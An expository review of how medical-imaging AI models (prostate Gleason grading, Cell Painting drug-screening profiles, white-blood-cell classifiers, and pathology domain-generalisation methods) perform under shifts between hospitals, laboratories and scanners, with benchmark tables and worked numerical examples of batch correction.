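The organisers of the Prostate cANcer graDe Assessment (PANDA) challenge made that comparison. In the 2020 competition, 1,010 teams developed grading software with 10,616 biopsies from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, then ran the software of 15 selected teams on biopsies that the teams had never had access to. The table gives the average kappa of these programs, and the sensitivity and specificity for cancer of one representative program:

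| Test set | Biopsies | Reference grades from | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (same two sources) | 545 | Panels of three or four specialists | 0.931 | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| United States | 741 | Panel of six specialists | 0.862 | 98.6% | 75.2% |
| Europe, external | 330 | One specialist | 0.868 | 97.7% | 84.3% |

Agreement remained high on both external sets, although the programs classified more benign biopsies as cancerous, usually as grade group 1. On 237 of the American biopsies, the programs agreed with the specialists about as well as 20 American general pathologists did (average kappa 0.828 against 0.820). The programs missed fewer cancers on average (1.9% against 7.3%), but the representative program's specificity was 75%, compared with 95% for the representative pathologist.

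Bulten and colleagues attribute the false alarms to differences in the data and to thresholds the teams had chosen using only European slides. Different grading conventions are an unlikely cause, because when European specialists graded American biopsies and American specialists graded European ones, each panel's majority vote agreed closely with the other region's reference grades (kappas of 0.939 and 0.943).

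The American result is stronger evidence than the European one because the training data included neither its laboratories nor its graders. The specialist who graded the external European set had also graded the Swedish training slides, so that set tested new slide preparation and scanning but not a new grader.

### Why agreement held up

One likely reason is that the training data came from two sources with different scanners and graders. The Dutch training grades came from routine pathology reports, and the Swedish ones from a single specialist. Several leading teams also removed or relabelled training slides whose grades looked wrong, and all 15 teams combined several models.

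Gustafsson and Rantalainen (2024), in *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts*, tested how well models grade when their training slides come from only one source. They trained attention networks on frozen embeddings from 11 pathology models and from a network trained on everyday photographs. With UNI embeddings, kappa was 0.888 when Radboud and Karolinska both supplied training and test slides. It fell to 0.247 when the network was trained only on Radboud slides and tested on Karolinska slides. All the other encoders also did much worse with this change.

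Giving both hospitals equal shares of every grade narrowed the gap only slightly, so prior shift was not the main cause. Adding more Radboud slides did not improve performance on Karolinska slides. But replacing a small share of a 4,000-slide training set with Karolinska slides raised kappa almost to the level reached by training on Karolinska slides alone.

Gustafsson and Rantalainen blame the appearance of the images, which they deliberately did not normalise or augment. Their design cannot fully separate the effects of appearance and grading habits, because different pathologists labelled the two hospitals' slides and the added slides reflected both. Still, grading habits alone probably wouldn't lower kappa to 0.25, since kappas between specialists generally lie between 0.41 and 0.80, according to *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer* (2020).

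The task itself may also have helped. Gleason grading is based only on the arrangement of the glands, not on details of the nuclei, such as those that identify a dividing cell. A change of stain or scanner probably obscures the arrangement less than it obscures fine detail.

### Later tests in Iraq, Sweden and England

*Foundation Models* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) compared two foundation models with a network trained entirely for prostate grading, using more than 100,000 biopsies from 15 sites in 11 countries. The foundation models were useful when labelled slides were scarce. With enough labels, the specialised network did as well or better, made fewer serious grading errors and varied less between scanners.

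Muhammad Ali and colleagues applied these models to 339 slides from a hospital in Erbil, without any local adjustment. The training slides had all come from Sweden and Norway. On the 59 slides that three pathologists graded, the average kappa was 0.801 between models and pathologists and 0.799 between the pathologists themselves. Because the sample was small, the uncertainty range for the models' kappa was wide, from 0.61 to 0.90, and the study could have missed a moderate loss in performance. The specialised network correctly classified 94.5% of benign slides, compared with 88.4% for the version built on Virchow2 and 85.4% for the one built on UNI.

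Some of the models' apparent errors depended on which pathologist had graded the slide. A Norwegian pathologist re-examined nine slides on which the grades from at least two models differed seriously from those of both Iraqi pathologists. With his grades as the reference, eight of UNI's nine errors disappeared, as did four of the specialised network's five. He reviewed only slides that had counted against the models, so this check could lower their error counts but not raise them. He would also have wanted extra stains before diagnosing any of these slides.

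In *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026) ran a larger Swedish test of the specialised network, using 10,366 biopsy cores (the thin cylinders of tissue that a biopsy needle removes). The cores came from 14 regions and dated from 1998 to 2015. Pathologists had regraded them under the 2014 rules, so the old grades did not cause a posterior shift. Kappa was 0.86 overall and between 0.79 and 0.92 in individual regions. On cancers alone, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.81, partly because some regions had few cancers.

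Much of the remaining disagreement occurred where pathologists also disagreed. On 548 cancerous cores that two pathologists had scored differently, the network's average kappa with three pathologists was 0.62, while each pathologist's average with the other two was between 0.57 and 0.67. Agreement declined more on older slides for the foundation models than for the specialised network, whose kappa was 0.83 on the oldest slides and 0.87 on the newest.

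Ji, Zelic and colleagues also compared the network's grades with deaths from prostate cancer. Patients it placed in grade group 3 had about twice the risk of those in group 1. The risk in group 2 was 1.27 times that in group 1, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison therefore could not show whether the network put the disputed border between groups 1 and 2 in the right place.

Disagreement is also common in routine practice. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes 386 cases at two English hospitals in which pathologists recorded a diagnosis before consulting a commercial program. In 142 cases, the pathologist and the program differed enough that the study's rules required a second opinion. The hospitals changed 21 diagnoses, including 19 grades. The final grade matched the program's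 in only nine of those 19. In two cases, the pathologist had chosen group 3 and the program group 4, but the final grade was group 2.

### Grade patterns or features of the slide?

These evaluations tested complete systems trained on thousands of slides. In PANDA-PLUS-Bench (December 2025), Ebbert and Della Corte examined the embeddings such systems use, to find out whether a classifier built on them recognises Gleason patterns or merely finds tiles from the same slide.

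Their nine PANDA slides all came from Radboud, and one team had marked the patterns gland by gland. Changes of hospital or labelling team therefore cannot explain a drop in accuracy. The researchers used a nearest-neighbour classifier in two ways. For the within-slide score, they trained it on 80% of a slide's tiles and tested it on the rest. For the between-slide score, they trained it on eight slides and tested it on the ninth:

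| Model | Within slides | Between slides | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HistoEncoder | 79.6% | 59.7% | 20 |
| UNI | 76.7% | 51.9% | 25 |
| Virchow | 71.5% | 50.8% | 21 |
| Phikon | 74.6% | 47.7% | 27 |
| UNI2 | 71.5% | 47.6% | 24 |
| Virchow2 | 71.8% | 47.2% | 25 |
| Phikon-v2 | 72.2% | 47.2% | 25 |

Part of the gap is a prior shift, because the slides contain different proportions of each pattern. Going by the published tile counts, a classifier that always gave the most common label in its training tiles would score about 55% within slides and 46% between them, which accounts for about 9 points of the gap. The last four models in the table did barely better than this classifier on a new slide.

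HistoEncoder's lead may come partly from its larger input tiles, not only from its training on prostate tissue. Its tiles were 512 by 512 pixels and the other models' were 224 by 224, so each of its tiles covered about five times as much tissue, which makes gland arrangement easier to judge.

Ebbert and Della Corte suggest that models could lose similar amounts of accuracy on new patients in a clinic. But a nearest-neighbour classifier with eight training slides is much weaker than the systems in PANDA. Ebbert and Della Corte also suspect that PANDA's scores are high partly because models recognise individual patients. Bulten and colleagues, however, kept each patient's biopsies entirely in either the development data or the internal test set. The risk is greater for later researchers who split the public PANDA slides at random, as Gustafsson and Rantalainen did, because the public data do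 not identify the patients.

Converting the tiles to greyscale lowered between-slide accuracy by 0.5 to 4 percentage points, and the slide of origin remained easy to identify. Ebbert and Della Corte conclude that texture, tissue structure and file compression, as well as colour, make a slide identifiable.

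## Drug-screening images and blood cells from other laboratories

Models for microscope images of separate cells lose much of their accuracy in a new laboratory, even though these images avoid some of the difficulties of tissue. They don't require anyone to cut a section or judge how glands are arranged, and in drug research the experimenter knows how each cell was treated.

### Cell Painting and its batch effects

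Drug researchers often want to know what a compound does to cells before they know which protein it acts on. In Cell Painting, they grow cells in the wells of a plate, then add a compound or switch off one gene in each well. Six fluorescent dyes mark eight parts of the cell, including the nucleus and the mitochondria, and a microscope records them in five colour channels. Software turns the images of each well into a profile, a list of numbers that describes the cells. Compounds with similar profiles may act in the same way, so comparing a new compound's profile with others can give a clue to its mechanism.

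The profile can be a neural network's embedding or a set of conventional measurements. CellProfiler, the standard program for conventional measurements, outlines each cell and measures features such as size, shape, brightness and texture. *Evaluating batch correction methods for image-based cell profiling* (Arevalo, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reagents cost less than 25 cents per well and that each well yields 1,000 to 2,000 cells, so a laboratory can afford to test thousands of compounds.

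Batch effects arise between wells, plates, batches (groups of plates processed together) and laboratories. Cells in the outer rows and columns of a plate grow differently from those in the middle, so a well's position affects its profile. Within one laboratory, lamp brightness, dye concentration and cell growth can change between batches. Laboratories also use different microscopes and protocols.

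The JUMP Cell Painting Consortium, a group of drug companies, technology providers and non-profit organisations, produced a public dataset that covers all four levels. Its 13 sites tested 116,753 compounds and also switched off or overexpressed thousands of genes. Every batch included a plate with the same 302 compounds. The other plates each had control wells that received only DMSO, the solvent used for the compounds. The shared compounds serve much the same purpose as rescanned slides in pathology, except that each laboratory treats fresh cells.

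### Matching treatments across laboratories

In *MorphoHELM*, Hayir, Crawford and Lu (2026) used JUMP and one older dataset to test how robust profiles are to these batch effects. For each compound, they ranked all the others by similarity and checked whether compounds with the same known mechanism came near the top. They did the same for genes with related functions. In a third task, they checked whether a well's nearest neighbour had received the same treatment.

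They repeated the tasks with increasingly strict rules about which matches count. At first any well can match. The next rule excludes wells from the same batch, and a stricter one excludes everything from the same laboratory. A separate rule excludes wells in the same position on their plates. Without such rules, a model can get credit for matching two wells that look alike because they went through the same staining bath. This effect can be large. In an earlier benchmark, RxRx1, models identified the gene that had been switched off with more than 80% accuracy, but with only about 40% once the benchmark held out whole batches.

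Every model in MorphoHELM did best at finding shared mechanisms when any match was allowed, and worst when matches had to come from another laboratory. In that condition, for every model, fewer than 5% of compounds had significantly more matches than expected. Hayir and colleagues treat 5% as the level of chance and conclude that the models did barely better than guessing.

But the true level of chance is probably lower. The dataset has 1,845 compounds and 698 mechanisms, so many compounds share theirs with only one or two others. The test looks for matches in the top 1% of the ranking, and a random ranking would put a single partner there only 1% of the time. A compound tested in several batches also has to succeed in more than half of them. A result below 5% may therefore still contain some signal, though too little to be of much use in practice. Part of the drop also comes from noisier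 profiles, because the unrestricted test averages all of a compound's replicates and the stricter ones average fewer.

Finding the same compound was easier than finding a different one with the same mechanism. Among about 300 compounds with strong effects, a random guess would be right 0.33% of the time. The weakest models were right about ten times as often, even when the match had to be in a different position on the plate. Requiring matches from a different position lowered performance more than excluding matches from the same laboratory did, so position alone can make wells look alike. On a larger set of 30,138 compounds, many with weak effects, all methods already did very badly across laboratories.

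### Encoders trained on photographs and on cells

DINOv2, trained on everyday photographs, did better in most settings than the three encoders trained on microscope images (OpenPhenom, SubCell and CLOOME). It did less well in the pathology comparison, where it kept hospital and tissue apart fairly well but classified tissue poorly. Hayir and colleagues suggest that a model learns a wider range of general features from photographs than from a narrower set of images.

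CellProfiler's conventional measurements were better still at finding replicates. They benefited most from the benchmark's processing, which rescales the features on each plate and compresses every profile to 64 numbers. Many of CellProfiler's measurements overlap, and compression removes this redundancy. Without compression, the neural networks matched CellProfiler and sometimes outperformed it. The margins of error for DINOv2, CellProfiler and a ResNet trained on photographs overlapped in most settings, so the ranking of these three is uncertain.

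The methods also differed in which compounds they found matches for. The two networks trained on photographs found matches for similar sets of compounds, while CellProfiler and the microscopy encoders identified mechanisms that these networks missed. A laboratory that keeps only the method with the highest average would miss those mechanisms.

*Same Encoder, Different Winner* (Treis, Moshkov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ranking also depends on the question asked. The researchers prepared four versions of the same cell images. The first is a square crop centred on the cell, with parts of its neighbours visible. In the second, everything outside the cell is black. The other two add marks in the corners of these images to encode how crowded the cells are. The researchers fine-tuned three encoders on each version, using three datasets.

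The table gives results for RxRx3-core, in which each treatment switches off one of 735 genes. Recall is the success rate at finding a well with the same treatment among the ten nearest neighbours from other batches. The last two columns give the median correlation between CellProfiler's measurements and predictions of them from the embeddings:

| Encoder | Recall, whole crop | Recall, cell only | Correlation, whole crop | Correlation, cell only |
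|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubCell | 31.3% | 10.0% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DINOv3 | 29.6% | 12.3% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| OpenPhenom | 12.1% | 3.5% | 0.31 | 0.43 |

With whole crops, ranking the encoders by recall gives the opposite order to ranking them by how well they predict cell measurements. Blacking out the surroundings lowers recall for every encoder but improves the prediction of cell measurements.

Removing the cell's surroundings affected a third measure, replicate mAP, much less than it affected recall. Replicate mAP is 1 if all wells with the same treatment rank above the untreated controls. SubCell scored 0.760 with whole crops and 0.716 with the cell alone, so it kept 94% of its score but only 32% of its recall. Treis and colleagues attribute the contrast to the change of batch and conclude that information from the background does not transfer, but their figures fit this explanation poorly.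 If the background were useful only within a batch, whole crops would lose their advantage in a new one, yet their recall there was three times that of the cell alone. Recall is also the harder measure, because the encoder must tell 735 treatments apart, while replicate mAP only requires treated cells to look different from untreated ones.

It is still unclear what useful information the background contains. It may be a real effect of the treatment on neighbouring cells, or a shortcut such as the position of the well. Crowding explains little of it, since the corner marks raised SubCell's recall for isolated cells only from 10.0% to 11.7%. Removing the background made much less difference on JUMP. The consortium had varied the plate layouts across sites, which weakens any link between background and treatment. The training procedure also favoured features shared between sites, so the layouts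 may not be the only reason for the smaller difference.

### Correcting batches with controls

The DMSO wells, which have no equivalent in pathology, contain the same type of cell as the rest of the plate and no active compound, so differences between the controls on two plates are mostly technical. Estimating the correction from these wells avoids the error ComBat introduced in the earlier example of two hospitals with different shares of tumours.

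Suppose untreated cells have a brightness of 100 on plate 1 and 120 on plate 2, because the lamp was stronger, and toxic compounds lower brightness by 30. On plate 1, 90% of the compounds are toxic, and on plate 2 only 10%. The average brightness of treated wells is then 73 on plate 1 and 117 on plate 2:

| Well | Brightness | Minus the plate's average | Minus the controls' average |
|---|---|---|---|
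| Toxic compound, plate 1 | 70 | −3 | −30 |
| Harmless compound, plate 1 | 100 | 27 | 0 |
| Toxic compound, plate 2 | 90 | −27 | −30 |
| Harmless compound, plate 2 | 120 | 3 | 0 |

Subtracting the plate's average makes a toxic compound on plate 1 look much like a harmless one on plate 2, whereas subtracting the controls' average recovers the true effect. This requires enough control wells for a stable average, and Serrano, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling*, recommend at least nine.

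Controls can also show how the measurements vary together. *Improving Molecular-Morphology Contrastive Pretraining using Deep-Learning-based Morphology Profiles* (2026) uses a method called CORAL, which transforms the embeddings X from one laboratory as follows:

corrected X = X × Cₛ^(−1/2) × Cₜ^(1/2)

Cₛ is the covariance matrix of that laboratory's control wells, and Cₜ is the matrix for a reference laboratory. With a single measurement, if the controls have a standard deviation of 2 in one laboratory and 3 in the reference laboratory, the method multiplies every value by 1.5. Without the correction, the embeddings grouped by laboratory instead of by compound.

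### How correction can erase biology

A related method, sphering, rescales the data so that the controls vary equally in every direction. It assumes that any variation among controls is technical noise, so it shrinks the directions in which they vary most. Suppose the controls have a standard deviation of 4 in brightness and 0.1 in a measure of nuclear shape. A compound changes brightness by 8, and random error changes the shape measure by 0.1. After sphering, these changes become 2 and 1, so the compound's effect falls from 80 times the size of the error to twice its size.

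This happened on JUMP data in a comparison by Caruzzo and Ye (2025), in *CellPainTR*. Their own method is a neural network that receives CellProfiler's measurements together with a code for the laboratory. It learns to give wells with the same compound similar embeddings, first within each laboratory and then across laboratories. In the table, the mixing score measures how well the batches blend, and the biology score measures whether related wells stay together. The overall score is the average of the two:

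| Method | Mixing | Biology | Replicate mAP against controls | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further correction | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Harmony | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Sphering | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| CellPainTR | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Sphering mixed the batches slightly better but made treated cells much harder to tell from untreated ones. Batch mixing alone doesn't measure whether a method preserves that difference, because replacing every profile with random numbers would mix the batches perfectly.

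CellPainTR's advantage was larger on an older dataset from another laboratory, where it raised the overall score from 0.26 to 0.40 without retraining. Most of the gain came from better mixing. Replicate mAP rose only from 0.05 to 0.07, so finding the same compound again remained very difficult. The test was hard because the two datasets shared only 275 of the 4,765 measurements the model takes as input.

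Combined scores for other methods need similar care. *Scalable Batch Correction for Cell Painting via Batch-Dependent Kernels and Adaptive Sampling* (Ravi, Vadvalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes BALANS, which replaces each profile with a weighted average of similar profiles from all batches. On a JUMP set with more than 80,000 compounds, BALANS raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.50. One measure of whether clusters match compounds doubled from 0.23 to 0.46, but another rose only from 0.00 to 0.01. Hayir and colleagues tested this kind of score by randomly shuffling the treatment labels. A different correction method, scVI, still kept at least half of its lead over uncorrected data, because most of that lead came from batch mixing and did not depend on the labels.

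No method has yet adequately removed batch effects from drug-screening images when they come from many laboratories and several types of microscope. Arevalo and colleagues tested ten correction methods in 2024. For a single laboratory with many replicates, basic processing was nearly enough. With three laboratories that used the same type of microscope, several methods grouped wells containing the same compound. With five laboratories, three types of microscope and 82,412 compounds, none of the methods was adequate. Harmony and Seurat RPCA were the most consistent. Sphering, the only method of the ten that relied on control wells, did not help across laboratories. Control wells show how untreated cells differ between two microscopes, but a microscope may also change how a drug's effect appears.

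### White blood cells on four imaging systems

The same problem arises with blood smears in the clinic. Laboratories count each type of white blood cell in a smear to help diagnose infections and leukaemia, and software can classify the cells from images. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiya, 2026) tested 15 frozen encoders on this task, training linear probes on images from one collection, Acevedo, and applying them unchanged to three others. Each collection came from a different imaging system, which for one of them, Raabin, was a smartphone attached to a microscope.

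They measured performance with macro-F1, which calculates F1 for each cell type and averages the results, so rare types count as much as common ones. The table shows six of the encoders:

| Encoder | Main training images | Acevedo (home) | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| DinoBloom-S | Blood cells | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
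| Lunit-DINO | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 |
| Phikon | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
| RedDino | Red blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B | Everyday photographs | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |

All 15 encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on the source collection. Sharma and Tapadiya report that scores fell by 34% to 72% on the other collections, although the individual results in their paper show falls of 29% to 75%. The encoders averaged 0.52 on Matek, 0.55 on MLL23 and 0.35 on Raabin.

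Home scores were of little use for choosing an encoder. Their rank correlation with the new scores was 0.62 for Matek, 0.43 for Raabin and 0.27 for MLL23. The home scores were so close together that tiny differences decided their order. DinoBloom-L ranked first at home and on Matek but tenth on MLL23. It was given smaller images than it was designed for, and at full size it would have ranked around the middle. Its results are surprising because its developers had trained it on images from all three new collections.

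Different labelling schemes explain little of the fall, because the comparison used only five cell types that all four collections share. The laboratories may still distinguish these types by different criteria, which the study did not test. Class proportions cannot be the main cause either, because recall for a single cell type does not depend on them and was sometimes very low. On MLL23, DinoBloom-B classified 16% of lymphocytes correctly and 57% as neutrophils, while DINOv2-B classified 82% of the same cells correctly.

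The home scores are probably somewhat too high, which would exaggerate the fall. The collections do not consistently identify patients, so the researchers split the home data by image, and cells from one person could be in both the training and the test set. The patients also differ between the collections, since the Matek images come from research on acute myeloid leukaemia.

The imaging itself still seems to be a major cause of the failures. Using cells of a single type, a probe identified which of the four systems had produced each image with 99% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Removing the three embedding directions that most separated the systems raised average macro-F1 on the new collections by 0.063, with no loss on the original data. Simulated changes in staining did not reproduce the failures. DinoBloom was stable under them but still did badly on MLL23, so a test based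 on recolouring alone could have missed the problem.

### Confidence on a new scanner

The probes also assigned high confidence to wrong predictions. Their average calibration error rose from 0.004 on the original collection to 0.35 on the new ones. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. If one of two classes scores 4 points higher than the other, the model's confidence in it is 98%. With T = 4, the gap shrinks to 1 point and the confidence to 73%. The predicted class stays the same, so temperature scaling cannot improve accuracy.

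Choosing T on home data hardly helped, because the probes were already well calibrated there. Choosing it on 16 labelled cells from the new collection reduced the calibration error to 0.10. With 32 cells, which a laboratory could label in a few minutes, the error fell to 0.09, and with all the labels it fell to 0.07.

Improving accuracy without labels was harder. One method subtracts the new cells' average embedding from each cell's embedding but, like ComBat, goes wrong when the mix of classes changes. Suppose one number in the embedding averages 10 for neutrophils and 0 for lymphocytes, and a new scanner adds 3 to both. If 80% of the new cells are neutrophils, the overall average is 11, and subtracting it leaves 2 and −8. Sharma and Tapadiya instead use the probe's predictions to average each cell type separately, then subtract the mean of those averages. Here that mean is 8, which leaves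 5 and −5, the same values that recentring would give on the home scanner with equal numbers of each type.

Ordinary recentring lowered macro-F1 by about 0.07 when the cell mix resembled normal blood. The balanced version raised it in all 18 combinations of collection and cell mix, by an average of 0.059. For individual encoders, it lowered macro-F1 in 29 of 270 cases. Wrong predictions distort the class averages, and the method achieved about 61% of the improvement possible with true labels. Correcting only for a change in class proportions lowered macro-F1 in all 18 combinations, and had also failed for dividing cells on a new scanner.

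### Plates of controls and single patients

A screening laboratory chooses in advance what goes on each plate, so it can include untreated cells, repeat a compound in several batches and take the median across them. A clinical laboratory receives one patient's blood and has no healthy version of it for comparison. If it adjusts the images until that patient's cells look average, it may remove the signs of disease.

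Harmony has to recalculate its corrections for the whole dataset whenever a new profile arrives, according to *Confounder-aware foundation modeling for accurate phenotype profiling in cell imaging*. A research group can rerun an analysis at the end of a screen, but in a clinic, recalculating could change the results of patients whose reports had already gone out.

A clinical laboratory can get closer to the screening design by correcting for the scanner instead of the patient. It could pool cells from many earlier smears, calculate the correction once, and keep it fixed until the scanner or stain changes. Pooled smears would easily supply the minimum of 32 unlabelled cells that Sharma and Tapadiya recommend for their balanced method. But their experiments covered only five normal cell types. The method would have to count a leukaemia patient's immature cells as one of these types, which would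 distort that type's average. Sharma and Tapadiya have not tested how much this would affect the results.

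## Thirty training methods compared on unseen data sources

The corrections for blood cells all required images from the new laboratory, which developers often cannot get in advance. Domain generalisation methods try to avoid this need by changing how the model is trained. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods. Most use data from several hospitals and train the model to favour features that work at all the hospitals.

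### Camelyon17 and its held-out hospitals

Many of these methods have scores on Camelyon17, a collection of 1,000 lymph node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch medical centres. The task is to find metastases, which pathologists outlined on 50 of the slides, ten per centre. The original challenge had slides from all five centres in both its training and test sets, so it did not show how a model would perform at a new hospital.

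*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world domain shifts, rearranged the 50 annotated slides to test this. Its version has 455,954 tiles, half of which contain tumour. Models are trained on tiles from three hospitals, tuned on tiles from a fourth, and finally tested on tiles from the fifth, which look the most distinctive.

In the original experiments, a network trained from scratch with standard methods correctly classified 93.2% of held-out tiles from the training hospitals, 84.9% of tiles from the fourth hospital and 70.3% from the fifth. The first figure is somewhat inflated because those tiles came from the same slides as the training tiles. To check whether the fifth hospital's tiles were simply harder to classify, the researchers moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which shows that much of the drop in accuracy came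 from the domain shift.

Accuracy at the fifth hospital also had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across ten runs that differed only in their random seed. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) trained a wider range of networks on the same data. Those with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. Comparing two methods with one run each would therefore mean very little, and WILDS specifies ten runs per method.

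The basic training method still gives much the same result. A rerun in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reached 96.6% on hospitals seen in training and 78.7% and 67.3% on the two others. But better methods have closed most of the gap. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a leaderboard that collects published scores, lists 92.1% for ordinary training with targeted augmentation and 95.4% for a self-supervised network, both from 2024. *Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* describes targeted augmentation as randomising only the differences between domains that have no real link to the label.

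### Five families of method

**Ordinary training**, or empirical risk minimisation, pools the tiles from all hospitals and minimises the average loss:

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here h is the model, ℓ measures its error on one tile, and n is the number of tiles. The method ignores which hospital a tile came from. It assumes that whatever predicts the label in the pooled data will also predict it elsewhere.

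**Feature alignment** adds a penalty when the network's features (the numbers it computes just before its prediction) differ between hospitals. CORAL, which also served to correct Cell Painting embeddings, has a training version that compares the mean m and covariance matrix C of the features for each pair of hospitals a and b:

average loss + λ × Σ [ ‖m(a) − m(b)‖² + ‖C(a) − C(b)‖² ]

This assumes that the features ought to have the same distribution everywhere, and hence that the hospitals have a similar mix of disease.

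**Adversarial training** makes the same assumption but enforces it differently. A second network tries to name the hospital from the features, and the first network learns features that make it fail. The first network minimises

classification loss − λ × (second network's loss in naming the hospital)

while the second network minimises its own loss. The best-known version is called DANN.

**Worst-domain weighting** concentrates training on the hospital where the model does worst. The standard method, Group DRO, minimises the largest of the hospitals' average losses. If three equally large hospitals have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, ordinary training minimises their mean, 0.3, while Group DRO minimises the largest, 0.6. Group DRO assumes that a new hospital will be no harder than the hardest one in training. A hospital with unreliable labels can also dominate training, because its loss stays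 high whatever the model learns.

**Augmentation** minimises the average loss over random changes T to each image:

average of ℓ(h(T(x)), y)

Data augmentation needs no record of which hospital supplied a tile. It assumes that random changes to the training images cover the real differences between hospitals and never alter the correct label. Stain augmentation is the usual example in pathology.

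WILDS tested CORAL and Group DRO on Camelyon17, along with IRM, which looks for features on which the same final classifier is best at every hospital. None beat ordinary training, which reached 70.3%, compared with 68.4% for Group DRO, 64.2% for IRM and 59.5% for CORAL. With ten runs per method, the standard error of each difference is about 3 points, so only CORAL's deficit is clearly too large to attribute to chance. For CORAL and IRM, tuning on the fourth hospital selected the weakest penalty tested, which suggests that stronger penalties did not help at that hospital either.

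Training methods that compare hospitals need data from at least two. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* trained ten algorithms on a single source. Group DRO, CORAL and a related alignment method gave exactly the same predictions as ordinary training in all six runs, because their extra terms had no second source to compare.

### Removing the hospital can remove the disease

Suppose 90% of the tiles from hospital A and 10% of those from hospital B show tumour, and training has given the features the same distribution at both hospitals. The final layer receives only those features, so it must label the same share of tiles, p, as tumour at each hospital. At least 90% − p of A's tiles and p − 10% of B's will then be wrong. These errors add up to 80%, an average of 40% per hospital, so the model's average accuracy cannot exceed 60%, even if every tumour could be identified from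 the tissue alone.

Adversarial training has the same limit. A feature that identifies tumours perfectly also predicts the hospital correctly 90% of the time, so the penalty pushes the network to discard it. As with ComBat, using the diagnoses can prevent this error, and here the developer has one for every training tile. Class-conditional alignment uses them to match tumours with tumours and normal tissue with normal tissue. But it cannot separate causes that act through the same biology. In the gene-silencing experiments that WILDS describes, a richer growth medium makes cells multiply, and so does raising the activity of growth genes. A model that learned to ignore the medium's effect would also miss the effect of the genes.

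Different shares of tumours cannot explain CORAL's poor result on Camelyon17, since WILDS gave every hospital equal numbers of tumour and normal tiles.

### The Warwick benchmark

Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, compared 30 training methods at the University of Warwick. They took ordinary training and 26 specialised algorithms from DomainBed, a public software collection, and added three methods that combine ordinary training with Macenko stain normalisation, stain augmentation or self-supervised pretraining. Every method used a ResNet-50 network. It was pretrained on everyday photographs, except in the self-supervised method, where it was pretrained on 19 million unlabelled TCGA tiles.

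The benchmark has three tasks:

- finding metastases in the Camelyon17 tiles from WILDS, with five hospitals as domains
- telling mitoses from look-alikes in 20,552 tiles from MIDOG 2022, with five tumour types as domains
- telling tumour from other tissue in HISTOPANTUM, a new set of 281,142 tiles from 160 TCGA slides, with four cancer types (colorectal, uterine, ovarian and stomach) as domains

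The researchers held out each of the 14 domains in turn and repeated everything on much smaller samples of the data. With nine runs for each combination, this came to 14 × 2 × 30 × 9, or 7,560 runs. The table shows F1 on the held-out domains for some of the methods. ARM is an algorithm that trains a model to adapt to each new domain:

| Method | Camelyon17 | Mitoses | HISTOPANTUM | Mean of the three | HISTOPANTUM, 3% of tiles |
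|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining | 0.952 | 0.761 | 0.917 | 0.877 | 0.920 |
| Stain augmentation | 0.961 | 0.760 | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.874 |
| ARM | 0.945 | 0.734 | 0.886 | 0.855 | 0.863 |
| Macenko normalisation | 0.929 | 0.739 | 0.862 | 0.843 | 0.869 |
| CORAL | 0.959 | 0.749 | 0.780 | 0.829 | 0.859 |
| Ordinary training | 0.954 | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.826 | 0.873 |
| Group DRO | 0.944 | 0.745 | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.860 |
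| DANN | 0.915 | 0.742 | 0.770 | 0.809 | 0.844 |

Self-supervised pretraining and stain augmentation had the highest mean scores, and ordinary training ranked 17th of 30. Most of the others had mean scores between 0.81 and 0.85, and two algorithms failed to train properly on at least one task.

Ordinary training averaged 95.6% accuracy on Camelyon17 here, compared with 70.3% in WILDS. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Zamanitajeddin and colleagues trained on four hospitals at a time and averaged the results over all five. But their average scores for the easiest and hardest hospitals differed by only 3.5 points, so no hospital can have been as difficult as the fifth one was in WILDS. Pretraining on photographs and standard augmentation probably account for much of the improvement. The main WILDS leaderboard excludes pretraining and colour augmentation to isolate the effect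 of the algorithm. Changes to the basic training setup made a larger difference on these tiles than any specialised algorithm did.

### Do the differences exceed the noise?

On Camelyon17, only one of the 26 specialised algorithms, CORAL, beat ordinary training, by 0.005. Stain augmentation led by 0.007, less than its reported variation of 0.009. On the mitosis data, pretraining gained 0.014 and stain augmentation 0.013. Both gains are larger than the variation between runs but much smaller than the 0.11 gap between the easiest and hardest tumour types. Five of the specialised algorithms also beat ordinary training on the mitosis data, the best by 0.010.

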